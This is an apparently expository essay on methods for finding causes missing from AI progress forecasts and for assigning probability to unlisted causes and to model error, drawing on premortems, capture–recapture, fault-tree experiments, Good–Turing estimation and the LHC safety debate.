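
### Wild cards

A wild card is an unlikely development that would have a large impact. In two reports for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, studied how to look for wild cards. The first was *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). Its committee understood that many existing lists of disruptive technologies came from experts who were mostly over 40 and from Western, English-speaking countries. It also warned that methods based only on historical data overemphasise gradual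 change.

The committee imagined ranking technologies by how often people mention them. Ordinary forecasts already include the popular ones, so the search should concentrate on those that people rarely mention. People may rarely mention a disruptive technology because they underestimate its potential effects, as with the jet engine, or because its market isn't obvious, as with the World Wide Web. The committee recommended looking in unconventional places, such as technical blogs, online games and science fiction, and paying attention to combinations of well-understood technologies.

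A group can practise this advice by taking two developments that people rarely connect and asking what could happen if they were combined. For example, a company might use idle home computers and training methods that need little communication between machines to train a large model without a data centre. That would weaken both chip controls and limits on electricity supply. The group writes down what would have to change first, in this case a large fall in the data that machines must exchange. It also chooses an early sign to watch for, such as a model trained across hundreds of sites that matches one trained in a single building.

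This exercise is good at finding combinations, and it could have found the one behind reasoning models. But 200 technologies form 19,900 pairs, so people have to choose which to discuss and will probably choose those that already interest them. The committee also required wild cards to be scientifically plausible, which in 1985 would have excluded superconductivity at 90 kelvin.

The committee had little evidence that such searches succeed. One of the three forecasting systems it examined, X2, had not yet produced enough data for a meaningful analysis of technologies. The committee therefore recommended a "persistent" system, which people update continually, keeping old predictions and signals so that they can measure its accuracy. An AI forecaster can do this with little effort by keeping a dated list of wild cards, including the rejected ones.

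### The premortem

In a premortem, people assume a plan has failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein described it for project teams in 2007. The leader presents the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all. The leader then revises the plan.

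A forecast date can be too early or too late, so it needs two premortems. If the median date for Automated Coder is mid 2028, one group could assume that it arrived in early 2027 and another that it still hasn't arrived by 2035. A group that considers only delays will miss causes that speed up progress.

In a 1989 experiment, participants who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it, but the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. People often misreport this as a finding that the method makes them 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, as Collins shows in *The premortem*.

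*How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016) reports a better test. The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo and recommend changes. The plan came from a real case in which people had missed potentially catastrophic risks. Judges who were not told the outcome of the comparison scored the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and more often named the risks missed in the real case.

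This result is directly relevant to the search for missing causes because the study measured whether people found risks that later proved important. But the study had at most 25 teams and only one scenario. Engineers can also reason about a torpedo's fuse from known physics, while the causes missing from an AI forecast may lie in politics or future research.

Most other experiments measured confidence. Collins describes one in which 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, and the premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also reports a fall in confidence, among 53 students assessing a university's response to a security breach. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between those who worked alone and those who worked in groups. These results suggest that a premortem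 can make forecasters widen an interval, but lower confidence does not prove that they have found the right cause.

The method may also direct attention away from the forecaster's own mistakes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball and football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success, but people blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely to act to improve their results. A forecaster using the wrong growth curve might therefore list wars and embargoes as reasons for failure but omit the curve. One remedy is to require half of the reasons to be errors in the forecast itself.

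### Cross-impact analysis

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in the 1960s to study how possible events affect each other. The forecaster lists the events and gives each one a probability. For every ordered pair, they then estimate how likely the second event would be if the first happened. Ten events require 90 of these estimates, and 20 events require 380. A computer can use the estimates to simulate many possible futures.

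The estimates often contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster gives a war over Taiwan a 10% chance and a severe chip shortage a 7% chance, but thinks a war would cause a shortage 80% of the time. The chance of a shortage must then be at least 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

The method can also point to a missing cause. A forecaster may expect high electricity prices and late chip deliveries to occur together, even though neither has much effect on the other. If so, the list probably omits something that affects both, such as a war that closes shipping routes, but the forecaster still has to work out what it is. The method cannot reveal an event that is unconnected to anything on the list, and estimates for pairs can miss effects that appear only when three events coincide. Its results are also no more reliable than the guessed probabilities they are based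 on, so it is better for checking a list than for producing new numbers.

### Asking people from other fields

Every procedure so far depends on who takes part. Shi and Evans found that influential papers often come from researchers working far from their usual field, which is one reason to invite outsiders. Wintle and colleagues recommend open calls for ideas, because academics tend to recruit people they know. The National Research Council also advised including younger researchers and asking people abroad in their own languages.

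It is better to show outsiders a forecast's assumptions and ask what in their own field could make one false than to ask them when Automated Coder will arrive, because they may know little about AI. A grid engineer might know that a planned power line will be five years late, and an insurer might know that no company will cover a certain kind of data centre.

Some evidence suggests that including people from outside the field does little harm to accuracy. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied forecasts of the results of 100 research projects and found that expertise in a field did not make people more accurate. But these forecasters were predicting outcomes that researchers had already defined, which is a different skill from noticing a missing cause. The conservation review found little evidence that participants' expertise was related to the topics that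 ten years of scans identified, so adding a new speciality may change the list less than the organisers hope. Outsiders also tend to suggest causes that AI researchers have already considered and rejected, so someone who knows the field has to sort the answers.

### Machine searches

Computers can search for unexplored combinations of ideas on a much larger scale. Mario Krenn and colleagues (2023) built a network of about 64,000 concepts from more than 143,000 AI papers, linking two concepts if a paper mentioned both. They held a competition to predict which unlinked pairs later papers would connect. The best methods relied on hand-picked features, such as how many neighbours two concepts shared.

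A predicted link means only that a paper will mention two ideas together, and most such papers have little effect. Gu and Krenn (2024) therefore used a network of ideas built from more than 21 million papers to predict which new pairs would lead to highly cited work. Their predictions are closer to what a forecaster needs, although citations don't measure a paper's effect on AI progress.

Neither method can predict a concept that does not yet exist. The program scores every pair of concepts in its network, which is about two billion pairs for 64,000 concepts. A new concept is in none of those pairs and has no neighbours from which to calculate a score. In 2017 such a program might have predicted a link between "language model" and "reinforcement learning", but it could not have predicted a link to "inference-time scaling" before researchers used that phrase or an equivalent one.

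Language models can describe an idea that has no name, so they are not limited to a fixed set of concepts. Even specialists in emerging issues underestimated this technology, as Wintle and colleagues thought that computers might never outperform people at understanding natural language. The closest tests of whether models can find missing drivers are about research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers, who judged ideas from a language model to be more novel than ideas from human experts. But when the model produced 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), researchers carried out some of the ideas, and ratings then fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ones.

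Current models are much stronger, so these results may understate what they can do. A direct test would take a model trained only on text from before 2024, show it AI forecasts from that time, and ask what they left out. Judges would then check whether its answers included greater use of computing power after training. A newer model might remember the answer, because it has already read about reasoning models. The test should also count wrong suggestions, since a model that lists 1,000 possible causes will probably include the right one.

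### When to stop

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate how many causes two teams have missed. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and then catch a second sample. If half of the second sample is marked, the first catch included about half of the lake's fish.

Suppose one team lists 20 drivers, another team working separately lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15 drivers, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all drivers, its 20 imply a total of 30. In general, if the lists have n₁ and n₂ entries and share m, the estimated total is

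N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here that gives 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 drivers in total. The teams have named 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different drivers, so about 5 are missing.

The answer depends on what counts as the same driver. One team may write "trade war" where the other writes "export controls", and someone must decide whether they match.

| Shared drivers | Different drivers named | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
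|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27 | 37.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 12 | 23 | 25 | 2 |

The teams should therefore agree on how broad an entry may be before they compare lists. Splitting a broad cause into several entries can also raise the total probability people assign to it.

A more serious problem is that some drivers are much easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 60 drivers, 20 obvious and 40 obscure, and each team has an 80% chance of naming each obvious one and a 10% chance of naming each obscure one. On average, each team lists 16 obvious drivers and 4 obscure ones. The two lists share about 12.8 obvious drivers (20 × 0.8 × 0.8) but only 0.4 obscure ones (40 × 0.1 × 0.1). The formula then gives a total of about 30 drivers (20 × 20 / 13.2). Together the teams have named about 27, so they appear to be missing 3 or 4 but are actually missing about 33.

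Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Teams that read the same papers name the same drivers, and the large overlap makes their lists look nearly complete. In the extreme case, drivers that neither team could ever think of have no effect on the estimate. The problem is severe when both lists come from the same language model, because the model repeats itself so often.

Choosing teams from different fields reduces this bias but can create the opposite one. If one team knows only chips and the other only politics, their lists may share few drivers even if the combined list is nearly complete, and the formula will then overestimate the total. Each team should therefore cover the whole forecast and have a different mix of backgrounds.

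A forecaster can use the estimate to decide whether to keep searching, but not to show that the list is complete. If two similar teams appear to be missing five drivers, a third team is worth recruiting. If they appear to be missing none, the forecaster should still try one team from outside the field. The forecaster can reasonably stop when an outside team adds nothing that would change the forecast enough to matter, for example by moving the median date by more than three months.

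## Giving a probability to causes nobody has listed

Even a thorough search will miss some causes. Forecasters can allow for these by adding a catch-all entry, such as "something else", because omitting it amounts to giving unlisted causes a probability of zero. They then have to choose a probability for causes nobody has described, and experiments suggest that people choose one that is far too low.

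### The car that will not start

The best-known evidence comes from a 1978 study by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, to show why a car might not start. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus one for "All Other Problems" (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). College students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, and others saw a version with only three of the six named branches. The instructions said the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

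Removing a branch from the diagram doesn't stop cars from breaking down in that way, so the probability given to that branch should have moved to the catch-all. Students who saw the full tree gave the catch-all 7.8% and gave starting, ignition and mischief a combined 39%. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have given the catch-all 46.8%, but they gave it 14%.

| People who saw a shortened tree | Missing branches | Catch-all in the full tree | Share it should have received | Share it received |
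|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the causes still on the diagram. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43% among the 29 students. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought that starting failures were less likely overall. A forecaster whose list leaves out politics may similarly blame too many possible delays on chips and underestimate the overall chance of delay.

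The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That is a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share into the catch-all, while students with the same tree moved 16%. But the sample was small, and the mechanics still gave the catch-all less than half of what they should have.

### Why the catch-all gets too little

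Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the probability of causes missing from a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind, which psychologists call a problem of availability. It may be ambiguous which branch a cause belongs to, so people file it under a named one. Or people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Availability was a broad problem, ambiguity made it worse, and trust in the tree explained none of the error. Warning people that the list is incomplete is therefore unlikely to help much, because they lack examples of what is missing.

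How the list is divided also affects people's estimates. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people start by giving every entry an equal share and then adjust too little. The full fault tree had seven entries, which would start at 14% each, and the shortened trees had four, which would start at 25%. Raising the catch-all in the same proportion would take it from 7.8% to 13.7%, close to the 14% that one group of students gave. The other two groups gave much more, so equal starting shares cannot fully explain the results. Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people learn more about a subject, but that even leading experts in decision analysis show it.

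Later work supports a milder version of this effect. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four earlier studies with a new sample of 603 Americans. One question asked for the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the week, in words that suggested either two possibilities (Sunday is hotter than every other day, or it isn't) or seven. The wording shifted people's answers in most scenarios, but by less than in the original studies, and the effect on choices between bets did not replicate. A forecaster can test for the bias by merging some entries, splitting others and checking whether the probability given to the catch-all changes.

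### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different numbers. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

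P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, explain that a broad description, such as a catch-all, usually has less support than its parts have in total when people judge them one by one. In an invented example, the named causes of a delay have a total support of 6. Three unnamed causes would each have a support of 1 if someone mentioned them, but together they have only 1.5 under the heading "something else". The catch-all then gets 1.5 / 7.5, or 20%. If the forecaster names the three causes, they get 3 / 9, or 33%, although nothing about the world has changed.

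Doctors make the same error. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put the last at 50%. The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. They put gastroenteritis at 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

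Forgetting cannot be the only reason, because the error also appears when everyone can see the alternatives. Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart attack patient to 52 expert doctors and asked each one about a single outcome: death in hospital, death within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten years. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. When medical students judged only whether the patient would survive the hospital stay or die during it, the two averages added up to 99%. The excess appears when people judge one outcome against several others grouped together. *Medicine in words and numbers*, a survey that compared ways of stating probabilities, also found totals above 100% in all three of its diagnosis cases, and the excess was larger for longer lists.

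The wording can change decisions too. In another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues, medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. 20% recommended a head scan when the text named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and 32% did when it also named four others.

More evidence for the listed causes can make people neglect the unlisted ones even more. Brenner and Koehler describe an experiment in which people judged the probability that each of five murder suspects was guilty, one suspect at a time. The probabilities added up to more when the case file contained stronger evidence against every suspect. Brenner and Koehler suggest that people who have a strong candidate are less likely to think carefully about the alternatives. An AI forecaster who has studied chips and algorithms for years may likewise give too little thought to other causes.

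The theory implies that the probabilities people give to two complementary possibilities add up to 100%, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments with totals both above and below that. The formula is therefore better for understanding why people give a catch-all too low a probability than for calculating a correction.

### When naming causes goes too far

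Redelmeier and colleagues recommend dividing broad categories into specific possibilities. This helps when the catch-all contains causes that someone can name, but it can also make the total too high. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein reported in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012) that people thought a branch was more important when it was shown as two branches.

Stories affect probability estimates more than labels do. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that the more effort professional observers of world politics put into exploring ways history could have gone differently, the greater the risk that they would give too much probability to too many of them. The economics blog Econlib (2006) recounts a similar exercise by Tetlock about the future, with vivid scenarios such as one in which Quebec secedes and the rest of Canada breaks up. People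 raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. The worst affected were "foxes", Tetlock's term for people who draw on many ideas, when they were specialists in the topic. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, dismissed the odd scenarios and did better.

This result partly reflects the period studied, since anyone who raises the odds of dramatic change will look less accurate in quiet years. It still matters for AI forecasters, because a group that has just held a premortem will have dozens of vivid stories in mind.

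Suppose a forecaster describes eight mutually exclusive ways in which politics, war or finance could delay Automated Coder by a year, and gives each a 12% chance. The total is 96%, which leaves 4% for everything else, including no delay. Before writing the scenarios, the same person might have put the chance of any such delay at 30%. The 96% is probably too high, and the 30% may be too low. It is better to set the total from how often comparable delays have happened, then divide it among the scenarios and a catch-all for unlisted causes. If the total is 30% and the catch-all gets a third of it, the eight scenarios share 20%, or 2.5% each.

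### Estimating the missing mass

A forecaster can also estimate the catch-all from how often past events were of a new kind. The probability that the next event will be of a kind not seen before is called the missing mass. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953, with applications to the sampling of animal species. The Good–Turing estimate is

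missing mass ≈ N₁ / N

where N is the number of events and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

To see why this works, suppose we remove one event at random from the record. If it is the only one of its kind, it would be new to someone who had seen only the rest. The chance of picking such an event is N₁ / N.

If kind i has probability pᵢ of coming next, it appears exactly once in N events with probability N × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(N − 1). Summing over all kinds and dividing by N gives the expected value of the estimate, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N − 1). Since (1 − pᵢ)^(N − 1) is the chance that kind i has not appeared in N − 1 events, this sum is also the expected missing mass after N − 1 events. When N is large, the expected missing mass after N events is almost the same.

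Suppose a forecaster keeps a log of 40 trend breaks. Twelve kinds appear once, five appear twice and three appear six times each. The missing mass is about 12 / 40, or 30%. If breaks come at 0.5 a year, new kinds come at 0.5 × 0.30, or 0.15 a year, and the chance of at least one within three years is 1 − exp(−0.15 × 3), or 36%.

Even 40 events leave a wide margin of error. An approximation that the statistician Warren Esty published in 1983 puts the standard error at

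√(N₁ + 2N₂ − N₁² / N) / N

where N₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. Here it comes to about 11 percentage points, so a 95% interval for the missing mass runs from roughly 9% to 51%. The chance of a new kind within three years could be anywhere from 13% to 53%, even if every assumption behind the method is correct.

### What the estimate assumes

The method treats the events as independent draws from a fixed mixture of kinds, so their order should carry no information. Converting the result to a three-year probability also requires assuming that breaks occur at a steady rate. Both assumptions are probably false for AI. Governments had little reason to restrict AI chips before the chips had military or economic importance, so that kind of break became possible only as the field grew. One break can also cause another, as when a war leads to new trade rules.

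The log also has to be complete. People remember dramatic one-off events but forget routine ones, such as the fifth change in chip prices. If the log omitted ten breaks, all of familiar kinds, adding them would lower the estimate from 12/40 (30%) to 12/50 (24%).

A larger problem is deciding which causes count as the same kind, as with capture–recapture. Export controls on chips and tariffs on servers could be one kind or two. The table uses the same 40 breaks and the same rate throughout.

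| How the forecaster sorts the breaks | Kinds seen once | Missing mass | New kind within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few very broad headings | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Broad kinds | 3 | 7.5% | 11% |
| The original log | 12 | 30% | 36% |
| Narrow kinds | 24 | 60% | 59% |
| Every break is its own kind | 40 | 100% | 78% |

Real records have the same weakness. The ten large, clear jumps that AI Impacts found are two transatlantic telegraphs and eight other technologies that appear once each, so sorting them by technology gives a missing mass of 8 / 10, or 80%. Sorting them roughly by cause instead gives two from crossing a threshold, two from a surprise in basic science, and six from an unusually ambitious project. No cause appears only once, so the estimate is zero.

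The most useful way to sort breaks into kinds depends on the forecast. Two breaks should count as the same kind if a single entry in the forecast would have covered both, with roughly the same effect on the same driver. The forecaster should write this rule down before counting, because it is easy to adjust the categories until the answer looks reasonable.

A forecaster may already have listed a kind that has never happened. War over Taiwan, for example, has never interrupted AI progress, but many people have thought of it. Suppose forecasters had named five of the twelve one-off kinds in the invented log before they occurred. Only seven would then have been missing from both the record and the list, which gives 7 / 40, or 17.5%, and a 23% chance within three years. The lower figure is the right one for a catch-all if the forecast has separate entries for the named possibilities.

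AI's history is too short to supply such a log. At 0.5 breaks a year, 40 breaks would take 80 years, and AI has been a research field only since 1956. Epoch AI's analysis of general capability contains only one break, so Good–Turing gives 1 / 1, or 100%. A forecaster can fill the log with breaks from computing, energy and biotechnology, but must then assume that surprises in AI resemble surprises in those fields. Capture–recapture doesn't require such a log, but it doesn't give the probability that a missing cause will occur.

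### Whether a catch-all can have a probability

Some philosophers doubt that any of these numbers mean much. Abner Shimony used the term "catch-all hypothesis" in a 1970 essay, "Scientific Inference", for the hypothesis that every theory scientists have seriously proposed is false. Shimony wanted scientists to stay open to this possibility. But people learn from evidence by estimating how likely it would be if each hypothesis were true, and the catch-all, unlike an ordinary theory, gives them almost no basis for that estimate.

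For example, suppose the time horizon of AI agents doubles in only three months. That is fairly likely if current trends are accelerating and very unlikely if progress has stalled. Under the catch-all "something else", it would be likely if the unknown cause is a breakthrough and unlikely if it is an obstacle. Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that nobody could assess the probability of evidence under the catch-all without predicting the future course of science.

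Salmon's answer was to compare only the named theories, since the catch-all cancels out of the ratio between any two of them. If A is three times as probable as B on the evidence, that remains true however probable the catch-all is. But a forecaster cannot work out A's probability from the ratio alone. If A and B are the only possibilities, A's probability is 75%. If the catch-all has a probability of 20%, A's is 60%, and if the catch-all has 40%, A's is 45%.

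A forecaster can report only the ratio, by saying that A has a 75% chance if the list is complete. This is honest, and useful to a reader who wants to supply their own catch-all probability. But it does not help someone who has to decide now whether to build a data centre, because the outcome of that decision may depend on a cause missing from the list. Acting on the 75% means treating the catch-all probability as zero, which is even harder to justify than a rough estimate.

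In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford gives a reason to assign the catch-all a large probability. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence as well as the ones they accepted. Darwin, for instance, explained heredity by supposing that particles from all over the body collect in the reproductive cells. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material, an idea later biologists adopted. If excellent scientists often failed in this way, today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too.

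Critics reply that far more people now work in science, and that they search for alternatives more thoroughly. Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger add in "The No Alternatives Argument" (2015) that a long, failed search for rivals is some evidence for a theory, because it suggests that few rivals exist. But that evidence is weak if the researchers share blind spots that would keep them from finding a rival.

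Stanford's cases also concern fundamental theories, while many causes missing from an AI forecast are ordinary things such as laws, shortages and changes in what companies buy. These are easier to imagine than a new theory of heredity, so the historical record should raise a forecaster's catch-all probability but can't determine how large it should be. Stanford's cases were also selected, like those in a book of failed predictions, so they don't show how often scientists had already thought of the right alternative.

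Sandy Zabell's paper "Predicting the Unpredictable" (1992) offers a way around Salmon's objection. It gives a probability that the next observation will be of a new kind without describing that kind. Zabell looked at how a record divides into groups of matching events, ignoring what the groups are called, and assumed that the order of the events does not matter. With some further assumptions, this leads to the rule

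P(new kind) = θ / (N + θ)

where θ is a positive number that expresses how varied the world is. A kind already seen k times has a probability of k / (N + θ).

Zabell traced the idea to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who proposed a similar rule in 1838. With θ equal to 1, the chance of a new kind after 40 events is 1 / 41, or 2.4%. But with that θ we would expect only about four kinds in 40 events, and the invented log has 20. A θ of about 15 fits the log better and gives 15 / 55, or 27%, close to the Good–Turing figure of 30%.

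Zabell's result shows that a probability for the unforeseen can be coherent and can respond to evidence. The forecaster still has to sort events into kinds, and has no reason to accept the rule if they doubt that the future will resemble the record. They also have to estimate the effects of a new kind of event separately, and will have to revise the probabilities once someone identifies the new possibility.

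One rough approach is to check how often past surprises sped AI up or slowed it down. Suppose that seven of the twelve one-off breaks in the log sped AI up and five slowed it down. Suppose also that a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by some date if nothing new happens, 70% after a surprise that speeds AI up and 20% after one that slows it down. With a 36% chance of a new kind of break, the milestone's overall probability is 0.64 × 50% + 0.36 × (7/12 × 70% + 5/12 × 20%), which is still about 50%. If all twelve breaks had slowed AI down, it would be 39%.

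## Combining a model's answer with the chance that the model is wrong

A forecast can go wrong because a new kind of event occurs, the code contains a bug, or the forecaster chose the wrong curve. Model error is the possibility that the model or the argument behind it is wrong, as distinct from uncertainty about the model's inputs. The model's output doesn't include this possibility, so the forecaster has to allow for it separately.

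### The formula

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a simple way to do it. Let X be the event and let A mean that the argument is sound. X can happen with A true or with A false, and these cases exclude each other, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives

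P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The model gives only P(X | A). The forecaster has to estimate P(A), which is how much they trust the argument, and the fallback probability P(X | not A), which is the chance of the event if the argument fails.

Suppose a model gives a milestone a 95% chance of arriving by 2032. The forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is right, and would give the milestone a 60% chance without it. The combined answer is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60%, or 88%. This is seven points below the model's answer, and it more than doubles the chance that the milestone does not arrive by 2032, from 5% to 12%.

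The effect is much larger when the model's figure is tiny. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is wrong, and the disaster has a 1% chance if it is. The case where the model is right contributes about one in a million, and the case where it is wrong contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million, for a total of about eleven in a million. If the disaster did happen, the odds would be about ten to one that the model had been wrong.

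Very high probabilities fall for the same reason. Suppose a model gives an event a 99.99% probability, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the forecaster would put the probability at 50%. The chance of the event not happening then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200.

### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues started with the retraction rate of scientific papers, which was about 6 in 100,000 in a large biomedical database. One statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Most retractions were for honest errors. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

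They then divided an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

Each part has failed in practice. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of the drugs they give, even though a mistake can kill. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the missing cause.

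The AI 2027 timelines model had errors of more than one kind. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, give an example of the bug in its code. If AI multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 at the milestone, the multiplier halfway was meant to be 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. The model itself was also flawed because it neglected diminishing returns to research. A more fundamental error would be a failure of theory, for instance if skill at software tasks that a computer can check turned out to have little to do with skill at research.

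A forecaster who gives the theory a 90% chance of being adequate, the model 85% and the calculations 95% should give the whole argument only 73%. An adequate model can still contain errors. For example, a model with a bug that moves its median by two weeks is still adequate for predicting the year.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together at very high energies. Before it began operating, critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others had worried that an earlier American collider, the RHIC, might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert everything it touched into more strange matter.

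The main reply was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe, many at higher energies, and the Moon and stars are still there. An influential paper used this argument to put the risk of strange matter at the RHIC below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the paper's upper limit on the risk.

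In 2005, after the RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on planets that survived. Their corrected version put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original estimate. The formula needs a separate fallback probability because an unsound argument for safety doesn't imply danger.

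The 2008 safety analysis of black holes made three arguments, with each later one needed only if the earlier ones failed. First, several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they probably could not lose their electric charge quickly, and charged black holes that could threaten the Earth would already have destroyed other bodies. Third, if they could lose their charge quickly, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe. Together, the arguments are much stronger than any one of them. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a million. But if one mistaken theory had a 1 in 10,000 chance of undermining all three, that shared weakness would account for nearly all the remaining doubt.

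Ord and colleagues asked what someone would have to believe to find the risk acceptable, rather than trying to calculate it. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in ten million. With a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is unsound, the probability of disaster if it is unsound must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument, although they stressed that the numbers were illustrative. In the 2010 journal version, they concluded that the risks were larger than the official estimates.

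This shows that the official argument was incomplete, but it is weak evidence that the collider was dangerous. Most flaws in a safety report have nothing to do with a disaster, just as most errors in an engineer's calculations don't bring down the bridge. That could start an argument for a fallback below 0.15%. The collider has since run for years without harm, but people would expect that whether the risk was one in ten million or zero.

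The case against taking a model's probability at face value is stronger when that probability is extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists behind the black hole analysis cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Even if the argument had only a one in a billion chance of being wrong, and disaster had only a one in a billion chance of following if it were, the combined risk would be 10⁻¹⁸. This is 22 orders of magnitude above 10⁻⁴⁰, so adding the original figure would make no noticeable difference to the total.

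### Where the fallback probability comes from

Rearranging the formula shows how much depends on the fallback:

P(X) = P(X | A) + P(not A) × (P(X | not A) − P(X | A))

Doubt about the model changes the forecast only if the fallback differs from the model's answer. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates this with a lottery that has a billion players. If the draw is fair, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion. The organisers may have rigged the draw, but there is no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else, so the fallback is also one in a billion.

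| Model's answer and trust in it | Fallback probability | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, trust 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 95%, trust 80% | 60% | 88% |
| 95%, trust 80% | 90% | 94% |
| One in a million, trust 99.9% | One in a million | 1 in a million |
| One in a million, trust 99.9% | 1% | 11 in a million |
| One in a million, trust 99.9% | 10% | 101 in a million |

A fallback can come from a base rate, such as how often similar technologies have arrived within a given time, or from a second model that does not share the suspect assumption. It can also come from the forecaster's opinion before seeing the model's output, but that opinion is hard to recover later. In December 2024, Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts moved from 2035 to 2032, partly because early versions of the AI 2027 model gave earlier dates than expected. If the forecaster's own opinion will be the fallback,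 it helps to write it down before running the model.

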